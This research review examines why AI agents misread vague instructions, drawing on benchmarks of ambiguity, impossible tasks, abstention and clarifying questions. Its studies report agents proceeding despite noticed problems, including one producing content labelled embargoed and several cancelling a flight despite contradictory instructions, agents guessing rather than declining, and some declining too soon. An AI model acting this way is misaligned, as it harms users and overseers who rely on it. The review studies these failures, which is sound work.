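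A simple tally did much better, at 97% under both sets of rules. For each item, the software counts each action's successes and failures. Once the failures exceed the successes by two, it removes that action from the options it shows the model. This result is some of the best evidence for the explanation, because the model kept relying on the agent's memory despite repeated proof that the memory was wrong. A larger model might do better than this one, which has only seven billion parameters.

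### Taking words away

An agent that relies on familiar wording should also struggle when a user leaves out details that another person wouldn't need. In *VAGUEBENCH*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) shortened household instructions from ALFRED to produce 1,303 pairs of full and short versions for AI2-THOR. Three annotators, working independently, had to agree that both versions meant the same thing and that the short one was still unambiguous in its scene. The researchers call failures on the short versions "ambient context illusion", meaning that the agent depends on helpful but unnecessary details.

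They tested four models, along with two established ways of organising an agent's work: ProgPrompt, which writes the plan as a program, and ReAct, which alternates reasoning and acting. Average task success fell from about 40% to 32%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell the most, from 43.5% to 28.4%, while GPT-4o fell from 49.1% to 39.5%. Losses grew as more kinds of detail were removed, from about 12% with one kind to 40% with four or more.

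| What the researchers shortened | Example | Relative fall in task success |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of objects | leaving out a colour or an exact number | 48% |
| Limits on the result | "on the counter next to the microwave" becomes "next to the microwave" | 47% |
| Background knowledge | "pick up the knife, cut the bread" becomes "cut the bread" | 41% |
| Steps and methods | "heat up the bread with the microwave" becomes "heat the bread" | 30% |

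These drops probably apply only to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, since they fit its overall loss of 35% and not the 20% average across the six systems. Removing object descriptions mostly led to empty plans, with the agent apparently unable to settle on a target. Removing limits on the result led to more plans that were malformed or couldn't run. Removing the source of an object, such as "from the fridge" in "take the cup from the fridge", did the least harm, and an agent can make up for it by looking around.

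Qu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real robot arm controlled by the same Qwen model. The arm succeeded in five of ten trials when told to put "the two earphones from red and blue cubes" on the table, but in only one of ten when told to put "the earphones" there. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. A larger test of 270 runs is more convincing, with success falling from 78% with full instructions to 46% with short ones.

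Their remedy is an addition to the prompt that tells the model to concentrate on the target object and its final state, not to assume details that the user hasn't given, and to ignore incidental information. With it, the Qwen model lost 11% of its success on short instructions instead of 35%. Part of that improvement comes from a lower starting point, because success with full instructions fell from 43.5% to 40.0%. It's also not obvious why the addition works, since an agent told to "heat the bread" has to assume a detail the user hasn't given, namely the microwave.

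### Are the short instructions really equivalent?

"Put the earphones on the table" means the same as the longer version only if there are no earphones other than the two on the coloured cubes. The researchers mention that the arm chose the wrong objects and that similar-looking objects made the problem worse, which suggests there were other objects it could choose. If so, the short instruction was underspecified, and the sensible response would have been to ask which earphones were meant.

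The same doubt applies to "next to the microwave". The researchers define this kind of shortening as one that allows more outcomes than the original instruction. An agent that puts the cup on a shelf beside the microwave has therefore followed the shortened instruction. Unanimous agreement among annotators gives some protection against such cases, but probably not enough when the category is defined by a change in meaning.

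Rewording an instruction may also hurt performance by itself. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into a robot's movements. When told to "switch on the stove", one model turned on a simulated stove every time, but when told to "switch on the hot plate", it did so 2% of the time. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports steep drops in performance in every model tested when only the wording changed. The planners in VagueBench are different systems, but their results hint at the same effect. One of the benchmark's nine subtypes replaces an action with an equivalent one, which needn't remove any information. Task success on those pairs fell by 15 points, the same as the Qwen model's overall loss. Many pairs combine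 several changes, so the drop can't be attributed to rewording alone.

Habits of language are a harder explanation to apply to the empty plans. If agents filled gaps in a short instruction out of habit, they should produce plans with the wrong details, not empty ones. But GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.6 points while its rate of empty plans rose by 8.6, and for three of the other systems the two changes were within about a point of each other. The published averages don't show whether the additional failures and the additional empty plans occurred on the same tasks. If they did, empty plans account for most of the drop in success.

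VagueBench may therefore be better evidence that agents are sensitive to wording than that they favor language over the scene. VagueBench and *HEAL* also tested only models from spring 2025 or earlier, which developers have since replaced, so the percentages they report are a poor guide to current agents.

### When the scene wins

Some agents instead follow the scene and neglect the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) trained a robot model without ever showing it an instruction. The model succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 simulated kitchen tasks, against 47.8% for a model trained with instructions. The training and test scenes were so alike that the task could usually be inferred from the scene alone. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) likewise reports that vision-language-action models tend to ignore instructions completely, even though small changes in the camera's position can ruin their performance.

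Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered the instructions given to two vision-language-action models and traced the effects inside them. Changing a direction or deleting the instruction had a large effect, while naming an object that wasn't in the scene had comparatively little. Watts and Cui had found one of these models very sensitive to "hot plate", but Wulff found it fairly insensitive to rephrasing. Both results could hold if most rewordings are harmless and a few are disastrous, since Watts and Cui were looking for the ones with large effects.

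An agent of this kind, standing beside a half-dug pool, might go on digging no matter what the player said, because it attends too little to language. Like the planners in *HEAL*, it relies on whatever cues were reliable in its training. A text-trained planner often relies on which words tend to appear together, and a robot trained on a few similar kitchens relies on how the kitchen looks. There is more evidence for this general reliance on training cues than for the claim that agents generally favor language over the scene.

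### Noticing and going ahead anyway

Habit doesn't fully explain why agents include absent objects in their plans, because the reasoning that some models write before answering shows that they often detect the absence. Chakraborty and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of a small Llama model that had learned to reason from the model DeepSeek-R1. Asked to do laundry in a room with a table, a cupboard and a plate, it wrote that the washing machine wasn't listed and called this a problem. It then wrote that "maybe it's implied" and included the machine in its plan.

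Other models avoided the absent object and carried out a different task. One, asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom, turned on the shower. Another, asked to pick up a cat, wrote that there was no cat and the goal couldn't be fulfilled, then switched to the goal of picking up some clothes. Neither response counts as a hallucination under $C_O$ or $P_O$, because the shower and the clothes were in the scene.

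The right answer in a contradictory scene is to refuse or return an empty plan. Among answers that mentioned no absent object, 74% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's did this, compared with 66% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 19% of Llama 3.3 70B's. Co-occurrence may explain why a model mentions a washing machine when the task is laundry, but not why it still gives a plan just after writing that there is no cat. That looks more like a result of training that rewards guessing.

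## The view that training rewards attempting over declining or asking

A model that writes that there is no cat in the room and then plans a different task has the information it needs to stop. One explanation for why it continues is that training and tests give credit for attempts but not for stopping. A model that reports the missing cat scores zero, the same as one that tries and fails, so even a poor attempt can't lower its score. Developers use such scores to train models and to choose between them, so they end up with models that make an attempt rather than stop.

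If this view is right, agents will often continue even when the problem is clearly visible. Changing what is rewarded should also change what they do, even if the scene and the wording of the instructions stay the same.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a language model to a student in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, so guessing is better than leaving a blank whenever $p$ is above zero. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Under exam scoring, guessing is sensible here because even a random date has about one chance in 365 of being right.

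A blank becomes worthwhile only if wrong answers cost something. Kalai and colleagues propose setting a confidence threshold $t$, stating it in the question, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A guess then earns, on average,

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$.

Suppose $t$ is 0.75, so a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, but its formula yields 3.) If an agent is 60% confident about which side of the house the player means, digging the pool would score $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points on average, so it should decline. Without the penalty, digging would average 0.6 points, so the agent should dig. At 80% confidence, digging would average 0.2 points even with the penalty.

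Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including one test of instruction following and one of software repair. Success rates in simulated households work in much the same way, because an agent that stops to report a missing washing machine gets no credit for the laundry task.

A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), showed how scoring only accuracy can discourage developers from adopting a method that makes models more reliable. In its tests, four leading models answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and declined whenever the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also discarded some right answers, so accuracy fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. Under scoring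 that deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same method raised Gemini's average score from 0.43 to 0.52 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28.

The researchers also tried stating the scoring rule in the question. The models declined more often as the stakes rose, but not often enough. With rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored lower than they would have by declining every question. A trained tendency to answer could explain this, but so could inaccurate confidence estimates. A model that estimates a 90% chance of being right, but is right only 60% of the time, will guess too often even if it follows the rule perfectly.

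The scoring argument proves which choice earns more points, but not that models learned to guess for that reason. Neither paper tests this by training two copies of a model under different scoring rules. The argument also leaves out much of what goes wrong with the pool. In the 2025 paper's example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, and the model answers about cellphones. Kalai and colleagues say that such ambiguities don't fit their definition of an error, which depends only on the question and the answer.

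Asking differs from declining because the agent can still do the task if somebody answers. Ordinary success scoring therefore already favours asking whenever the answer improves the agent's chances. Tests penalise asking mostly when nobody is there to answer. In a test that allows only one reply, for example, a question scores zero, just like a blank.

### Judging a question by what it leads to

Developers also train models on people's ratings of their replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that raters usually see the conversation so far and rank candidates for the next reply. A clarifying question looks incomplete at that point because its benefit comes later, so raters may prefer an answer that presumes one meaning. When the researchers asked who the highest-paid football player was, GPT-4 named soccer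 players and Gemini named an American football quarterback, and neither model asked which sport they meant.

Zhang and colleagues' account of raters is plausible, but they present it as speculation and did not measure what raters prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier work for the related claim that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

Their remedy is to judge the model's reply only after the conversation has continued. A simulated user answers the model's question, the model gives its final answer, and the question gets credit if that answer is the one the user wanted. Different users may mean different things by the same words, so the preferred reply is the one that satisfies the most users. Ties go to the direct answer, so a question is preferred only if it satisfies more users than answering directly would.

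After training on these labels, a Llama 2 model that could either answer or ask for clarification chose to ask on 56% of 1,960 test questions, up from 12% before. Its F1 score, a measure of how well its answers matched the correct ones, rose from 21.3 to 24.3. Llama 3 and Gemma models also asked more and scored higher. Changing the labels can make a model ask more, but it did little to improve the Llama 2 model's judgement about when to ask. The model's choices agreed with human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% if it had asked just as often but at random.

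Zhang and colleagues also tried conventional ratings, using a scoring model that other researchers had trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies. The resulting Llama 3 model had an F1 score of 30.9, against 36.5 with the new labels. Both versions always asked a question, so the comparison shows that single-reply ratings are worse at picking out useful questions, but it doesn't test whether they discourage asking.

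### Impossible and incomplete tasks

Several newer tests measure how often agents carry on when they should stop. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, describe FeasiGen, a method for making solvable tasks impossible. They ran three strong models on tasks in which agents use software tools, such as a payment function, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. Two annotators checked 283 of the 1,036 resulting tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible.

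The instructions told each of nine models to judge whether the task was feasible before starting, and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 did best but still proceeded with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, compared with 54.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. The lack of an option to stop can't explain these results, since the instructions explicitly offered one. Proceeding also cost more than stopping early, because it used two to five times as much text, depending on the model.

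Cheng and colleagues link the failures to training. Of the Qwen3.5 models, the largest least often continued when it should have stopped, while the largest Llama 3.1 model did so more often than the next size down. In its logs, the large Llama model tended to offer partial answers and alternatives instead of stopping. The researchers say this is consistent with training that rewards sustained engagement over refusal, but they inferred this explanation from the models' behaviour and did not compare training methods.

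Dividing the work between two models had a much larger effect. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B proceeded with 57.8% of the impossible tasks. When it only made the plans and GPT-OSS-120B carried them out, the pair proceeded with 2.6%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that listing the required capabilities before acting exposes the missing ones. Nobody retrained either model, so if training had given them a tendency to proceed, dividing the work was enough to suppress it. However, the 2.6% covers only impossible tasks, so a pair that stopped too readily would also score well.

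*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks, each containing a task that the agent should do and a near-copy that it shouldn't. The two differ by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the data, such as a missing detail, a contradiction, or a tool that fails halfway through. On the near-copy, the agent can either refuse or ask a question. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets none of the pairs right, and choosing at random gets at most 25%.

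The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but correctly held back on only 59.1% of those they should not have done. They held back about equally often whether the task was to alter data or only to write a report.

In several logged cases, agents noticed a problem and went ahead anyway. GPT-5.4 read out a label saying "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected content. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 74% of failures where the problem came to light partway through the task, the agent had already received the crucial information from a tool. That figure fits the view that training rewards attempting, but it probably overstates how often agents knowingly carried on, because a model can receive two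 conflicting dates in a tool's output without recognising the conflict.

Liu and colleagues also compared successive models from the same developers. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by holding back more reliably, with gains of 13 and 22 percentage points. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at doing tasks but worse at holding back. If restraint came automatically with skill, all four families should have improved at both. So developers' choices seem to matter, though we can't tell from this comparison which ones.

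### Paying an agent to ask

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) changed the reward directly in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*. In their task, Ask-to-Act, a simulated robot in a furnished home receives an order such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table", but the home contains several cups. The robot explores the rooms through its camera and can ask about an object's appearance, location or size. A language model with a full record of the scene answers yes or no.

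The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns reward. The reward at step $t$ was

$$r_t = r_1 S + r_2 G + r_3 Q - r_4 B - r_5.$$

$S$ is 1 if the agent completes the task, $G$ is 1 if it reaches a useful intermediate step, $Q$ is 1 if it asks a question that helps identify the object, and $B$ is 1 if it asks more questions than allowed. Otherwise each is 0. The numbers $r_1$ to $r_4$ weight these terms, and $r_5$ is a small penalty for every step, which encourages the agent to finish quickly.

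They trained the same small model with three versions of the reward, then tested it in new homes on familiar kinds of task and on new combinations of ambiguity.

| What earned reward | Success, familiar tasks | Success, new tasks | Questions asked for each one needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Intermediate steps | 34.9% | 16.5% | 3.8 familiar, 2.9 new |
| Completion, intermediate steps and useful questions | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 familiar, 2.5 new |

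The agent that earned reward only for completing the task never succeeded and never asked anything. Unlike in the exam problem, asking would have helped the agent earn its reward, because a simulated user was there to answer. The agent probably never found a successful sequence of searching, asking and delivering, so it had nothing to learn from. When it was rewarded for intermediate steps, it asked far more questions than it needed but still usually failed. Rewarding useful questions raised the success rate and reduced the number of questions.

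Training an agent on about 40,000 worked examples helped less. That agent succeeded on 48.2% of familiar tasks and 34.1% of new ones, and it asked too few questions on the new tasks.

Without any retraining, GPT-4o could outperform the specially trained agent, but only with information the robot didn't have. Given a complete written list of the objects in the home, it succeeded on 56.1% of familiar tasks. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised this to 96.2%. With the examples but only a partial list, which it had to fill in by exploring, it succeeded on 61.8%.

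Every Ask-to-Act order is ambiguous by design, so the training gave the agent no practice at recognising a clear order and carrying it out without asking. Even after training, it asked about two and a half times as many questions as it needed.

### What retraining can reveal about the cause

An improvement from retraining doesn't show that earlier training caused the problem. Ramrakhya and colleagues started with a small general-purpose model that reads images and text, which had probably had little practice at asking a user which cup to fetch. Rewarding useful questions may have taught it a new skill without undoing any habit of guessing.

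Better evidence would come from training copies of one model with rewards that differ only in the credit for declining or asking. The three rewards in Ask-to-Act come close to this, and show that rewards can shape how a small agent asks. The labels that Zhang and colleagues designed also increased how often their models asked. But they did not train a matching ask-or-answer model on ordinary ratings, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from judging the later conversation. Neither experiment involved retraining the large commercial models that carried on with FeasiGen's impossible tasks.

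Two models improved without retraining. GPT-4o asked well after seeing a few examples, and Qwen3.5-122B rarely failed to recognize an impossible task when its only job was planning. Both already had much of the ability they needed, so training may have affected what they do by default. Exam-style scoring would produce a default of attempting tasks. But worked examples and separate planning also make a task easier to understand, which could explain the gains even if incentives played no part.

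### Agents that decline too soon

Giving credit for declining can produce agents that give up too easily. If $t$ is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so an agent that is 80% confident should decline to dig the pool even though it would probably be right. In the paired tests by Liu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that held back when it should (79.0%) more reliably than it acted when it should (76.5%). Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5% of the tasks it should have done, yet the two models got almost the same share of pairs right. Gemini would better serve a user whose orders are nearly always clear.

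It is harder to balance attempting against declining when an object is missing, because an agent has to search before it can know that the object isn't there. In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in digital scans of real buildings. They started with instructions to go to a room and find an object, then wrote a second version of each that named a plausible object the room didn't contain. The main test had 718 such pairs in ten buildings that were new to the agents. An agent could keep moving, identify the object, or declare it not found.

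Their score for a single run rewards a thorough search as well as the right decision:

$$R \times D \times C \times \frac{\ell}{\max(d,\ell)} \times \min\left(1, \frac{d}{\ell}\right).$$

$R$ is 1 if the agent reaches the right room, $D$ is 1 if it makes the right decision, and $C$ is the share of the room's objects it has seen. $d$ is the length of the agent's search inside the room, and $\ell$ is the length of a reference search. If an agent correctly declares an object missing after searching for half the reference length and seeing half the room's objects, it scores only 0.25.

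The best system, ROAM, averaged 6.1%. It uses a trained navigator to find the room and a language model, GPT-3.5, to direct the search. ROAM reached the right room and made the right decision in 37.6% of runs, so its low score is partly due to harsh scoring. With GPT-4o it was right in 41.4% of runs but searched more than twice as far, and its score fell to 5.6%. Both language models are old, so current agents may do considerably better.

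Su and colleagues also adapted DUET, an older navigation system, by adding "not found" to its options. The adapted system scored 4.2% and saw less of the rooms than ROAM did. They explain that an agent trained to copy example searches can declare objects missing too early, because many routes are reasonable and the examples don't mark when a search is complete. The agent can therefore learn that it may decline without learning how much evidence it needs first.

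ROAM also made premature declarations. Of the cases where it wrongly reported an object missing, 55.7% came from failing to reach the right room and 31.0% from trouble recognising what it saw. Better incentives would do little for either problem, because an agent that searches the wrong room or doesn't recognise the object will report it missing even if its training rewarded honesty.

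## The view that user and agent share too little understanding

If a player in a village of three houses asks for a pool beside "my house", an agent can read the scene correctly, have every incentive to be careful, and still dig beside the wrong house. The player knows which house is meant, but nothing in the blocks shows it.

The third main explanation of agents' errors is that user and agent share too little understanding. People leave out of their instructions whatever they think the listener already knows. Another person would often know it, or would soon find out by asking or by trying something and watching the speaker's reaction. An agent often doesn't know it and does little to find out.

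Giving the agent the missing fact can help distinguish this explanation from the other two. If adding a sign with the player's name over the door is enough to make the agent dig in the right place, the agent mainly lacked information.

### How people make sure they are understood

In *Grounding in communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) gave an account of conversation that researchers still draw on. They call the process by which two people make sure they have understood each other "grounding". That word also means linking words to objects, so *establishing common ground* is a clearer name for the process.

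They divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something for the listener to consider. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it. In an example Clark and Brennan discuss, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, but he stumbles over the end of the question. Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and she answers "no". Her first reply shows Alan that she hasn't understood him yet, and her answer shows that she now has.

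Listeners can give this evidence without saying "yes". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, proposed that speaker and listener try to minimise their combined effort. The speaker prefers to offer a simple phrase, and the listener accepts it by letting the conversation move on. A player can say "my house" instead of a full sentence that rules out every other house, because most of the time the extra words would be unnecessary. If the two words aren't enough, the pair can fix the problem together.

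Speakers can therefore sensibly leave things out as long as the listener will signal when something is unclear. This fails when the listener appears to understand but doesn't. If an agent replies "Sure!" and starts digging, the player will reasonably conclude that it knows which house they mean.

How hard it is to check understanding also depends on the medium. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, explains that people writing emails or letters tend to send larger instalments before getting a response than people talking in the same place. Some game-playing agents are closer to email than to conversation. In the Minecraft run that ended with the dragon's defeat, the median program ran for more than half a minute before the agent moved to the next. A player who typed "no, the other house" early in such a program might have watched the agent dig much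 of the hole before it responded.

### How seldom language models check

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, measured how often a language model acts to establish common ground. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person gave emotional support, taught English, or asked for a charitable donation. At each of that person's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They then counted questions about what the other person meant, follow-up questions, and messages that only acknowledge, such as "I see".

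On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain such an act. In the emotional-support conversations, people asked a clarifying question in about 3% of their messages, and the model never asked one.

A model could also ask often but at the wrong moments. To check this, the researchers used a standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

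Here $p_o$ is the share of messages on which the model and the person match, meaning both ask or neither does, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would match by chance. Suppose each asks in 3% of messages, independently of the other. They will match on about 94% of messages, because usually neither asks, but kappa will be zero.

For follow-up questions in the emotional-support conversations, agreement (kappa) was 0.12 between the model and the person, compared with 0.36 between two people. When the researchers told the model to ask questions where necessary, agreement rose to 0.26. They describe this as little improvement, although it closes more than half of the gap. But the model now asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, compared with 28% for people. It also began to ask a few clarifying questions, but their timing matched people's slightly less often than expected by chance.

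This explanation overlaps with the one about training, since training may be one reason that models do so little to establish common ground. In a set of computer-generated preferences that developers use to train models, Shaikh and colleagues found questions in 13.8% of the preferred answers and 18.4% of the rejected ones. As they trained a small Mistral model on these preferences, its kappa fell for all three acts. The model did not ask clarifying questions less often, so the training mainly affected when it asked them. Llama models trained on preferences from real people used the three acts 7% to 12% less often, depending on the method.

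In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled logs of real chats between members of the public and OpenAI's models. Users clarified something in 6% of their messages and the models in 2%. The researchers summarise this as models being three times less likely to clarify than people. But they also labelled chats in which a person played the assistant, and these human assistants clarified in only 2% of messages too, so by this count the models clarified about as often as human assistants.

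There was a larger difference in how often users directly corrected a misunderstanding, which they did in 18% of their messages to the models and 3% of their messages to human assistants. The tasks in the collections also differed, so some of that gap may come from harder requests.

The models often gave more than the user had asked for instead of asking a question. They did this in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for human assistants. In a chat, a long answer can partly replace a question, because it can cover three readings of the request and let the user pick one. This takes more work for an agent in a game, which might have to dig three pools to cover three readings of a request for one.

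### Architects and builders in Minecraft

The Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, which Narayan-Chen and colleagues released in 2019, shows how people give and follow building instructions. It contains more than 500 typed conversations between an architect and a builder. The builder places all the blocks, in a space 11 blocks wide, 11 long and 9 high, by following instructions from the architect, who is the only one who can see the target structure. An agent with a new user has the same problem as the builder, because the user is the one who knows what the result should look like.

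In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) used 100 of these conversations to find out whether ambiguous wording leads people to ask questions. They combined two earlier sets of labels, one marking questions and the other marking phrases that could refer to more than one thing.

The conversations contained 182 clarifying questions and 218 confirmation questions. 77% of the conversations had at least one clarifying question, and 75% had at least one confirmation question. (The paper gives the two counts as 3.1% and 3.7% of utterances, but its total of 3,343 utterances would make them 5.4% and 6.5%.) The conversations also contained 40 ambiguous references, of which 24 pointed to part of the conversation, as "that" often does, and 16 pointed to blocks or places, such as "the red end" of a structure with two red ends.

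People asked many questions, but almost never about the ambiguous references. Madge and colleagues found only one ambiguous reference that was close to the subject of a later clarifying question. Many of the ambiguities were harmless. When an architect says "that's perfect", the builder can go on to the next instruction without knowing exactly what is perfect.

Most clarifying questions concerned details that the architect had left out. When one architect asked for two orange blocks to the right of the last one, the builder asked "how should they be oriented". Another builder asked "what color blocks?" So builders asked about missing details but let ambiguous references pass. Some also guessed what the architect wanted next, and a question like "Are we repeating the structure?" could save the architect several instructions.

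When a reference was ambiguous, builders generally picked one reading and acted on it. They also often placed the blocks and then asked "like that?" In Clark and Brennan's terms, the blocks are evidence of understanding, and by asking, the builder invites the architect to reject it.

Madge and colleagues then gave several language models the same conversations, each cut off at a point where a question might be needed, and asked them to write the next reply. The table shows how many questions each model asked in total and how many of the 16 ambiguous references to blocks or places it asked about.

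| Who replied | Questions in total | Ambiguous references queried, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Human builders | not comparable | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 276 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, told to think step by step | 303 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B, shown an example of reasoning | 327 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 278 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 354 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 383 | 5 |

The models asked about ambiguous references more often than people did, but less often about uncertainty over the task itself. Prompts that encouraged reasoning made Llama 2 ask more questions. None of the models acted first and then asked "like that?", as the builders tended to do.

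### "The previous one"

In one exchange, an architect told the builder to place blocks on each side of "the previous one". The builder didn't ask which block this was and seems to have taken it to mean the most recent one, since the architect's next message was "not the one you just placed". The builder then moved the blocks and asked "like that?"

At the same point, a model first generated a question about whether the blocks belonged on each side of the green block, for which it gave three coordinates, or near the vertical stack in the centre. The question was relevant, and an answer would probably have prevented the mistake.

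The model's question might not have saved any effort, though. The human builder's wrong guess led to a few misplaced blocks and a six-word correction. To answer the model, the architect would have had to read a long sentence, work out which block the coordinates meant, and type a reply. The misplaced blocks also showed the architect exactly what the builder had misunderstood.

In another conversation, acting first caused more work. The architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", and the builder built the wrong thing and had to revise the structure extensively after a second attempt at the instruction. The model output a question about whether the phrase meant a mirror image across the middle of the building area. Asking would probably have saved both people work. A question is worthwhile when the mistake it prevents would be more disruptive than the interruption, and rebuilding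 a structure takes much more work than moving a few misplaced blocks.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The models asked questions partly because they were told to. The prompt told a model playing the builder that it "MUST include a question" if an instruction was potentially unclear, and the required reply format had a space for one. The human builders had no such requirement. The comparison therefore shows that these models could find an ambiguity when told to look for one, but it gives little evidence of what they would do by default.

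Madge and colleagues tested the models on the subjects of the 400 human questions and on the 40 ambiguous references, but not on a sample of ordinary, clear instructions. A model that asked a question after every message would therefore have done well, so we can't tell from the totals whether the larger models had better judgement or were more inclined to ask.

The numbers for relevant questions are also very small. The difference between Llama 3.3 and the human builders comes from only five phrases, and one person judged whether each question addressed the ambiguity. With 16 cases, a gap between two and three, or even two and five, could easily be due to chance.

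The models may have failed to ask "like that?" partly because of the setup. Each model wrote one reply to a conversation between other people and never saw the architect's response to its work. The models were prompted to ask about unclear instructions, but not to check the result. A model that builds alongside someone for an hour, with instructions to check its work, might behave differently.

The human half of the study is more reliable, since it describes what people did in 100 real conversations. It also complicates the claim that agents go wrong because they don't ask enough. People who were good at this job rarely resolved an ambiguous phrase first and instead relied on a partner who was watching and could object straight away.

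### Agents that have to inform each other

Two studies of agents working with other agents help separate missing information from poor reading. *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025) introduced *MineCollab*, a set of Minecraft tasks in which teams of two to five agents cook meals, craft items or build from blueprints. The agents can message each other at any time.

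The researchers varied which agents had the instructions. In the easier version, every agent could look up the steps for a task such as making a bookshelf, while in the harder version some agents needed a teammate to explain them. In a cooking version, an agent might have the recipe for a baked potato while its own job was to make the cake. Performance fell by about 15% when agents had to communicate detailed plans.

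As in the test with the sign over the door, the model and the task stay the same and only the distribution of knowledge changes. In one failed attempt to make a campfire, an agent called Andy had the recipe and his teammate Jill had the coal. Andy wrote that he had sticks and she had coal, so they could make the campfire, but he never asked her for the coal. Jill, who couldn't see the recipe, concluded that they needed charcoal, and the two went looking for things they didn't need. In another case, Jill knew that a compass takes four iron ingots, but Andy didn't understand this from her messages and tried to make it with two.

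Agents can therefore leave things out much as users do. Andy, for example, wrote as though Jill could see the recipe. The missing recipes can explain only some of the failures, though. GPT-4o succeeded at 17% of the crafting tasks and 40% of the cooking tasks across the whole benchmark, so agents would still have failed often if they had all known every step. Some of the 15% may also come from the added length of the task, because explaining a long plan is extra work.

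Hirota and Higashinaka (2025), in *Investigating Feasibility of Large Language Model Agent Collaboration in Minecraft*, compared pairs of agents with pairs of people designing a garden together. They had agent pairs design 20 gardens with each of five models and took 20 human conversations from an earlier collection, all in Japanese. They did not test people building with agents because they considered it too costly for a first study.

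Human pairs averaged 24.9 messages per garden, while agent pairs averaged between 43.0 and 88.7, depending on the model. Raters found the human pairs' gardens more beautiful than those of any model, but they rated Gemini 2.0 Flash's conversations slightly more natural than the human ones.

The researchers also sorted all the messages into 11 groups by meaning. One group, affirmations such as "I think that looks great!", contained 48% of the human messages and none of the agents'. The researchers conclude that brief agreement helps people build common ground efficiently and that agents don't use it.

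The zero is misleading, however. In a conversation that Hirota and Higashinaka reproduce, a Gemini agent answers a proposal with "Building a glass enclosure sounds good!" and then suggests a height. Each message could go into only one group, so this one presumably went under suggestions. In another conversation, a GPT-4o agent responds to a proposal for a cobblestone path by placing cobblestone. The researchers treat this as a failure to respond, but on Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's account, going ahead with the next step is a valid way to accept a proposal.

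In the human example, one player says that "we" haven't built anything in a Japanese style for a while. The players had apparently built gardens together before, so a few words were enough to settle on a style. The agents in the study started each garden with no shared history, so some of their extra messages may have been a reasonable response to having little in common.

### Who causes the trouble in ordinary chats

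Outside games, Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford University (*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from April and May 2026. They found that 49.7% contained friction, which they define as anything in the conversation that slows the user's progress towards a goal.

They attributed 19.4% of the conversations with friction to the user and 38.6% to the model. They attributed the remaining 42.0% to both, because the user left something out and the model then misinterpreted the request. Nearly all of the friction attributed to users alone also came from requests that left too much out, so missing details played a part in about 61% of the conversations with friction, or roughly 30% of all conversations. The friction attributed to the model alone came mostly from limited capabilities (28.5%) and hallucination (8.3%).

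The large shared category fits the idea that many errors arise from the interaction between user and model. Users also did much of the repair, supplying missing material or directly correcting the model in about half of the conversations with friction.

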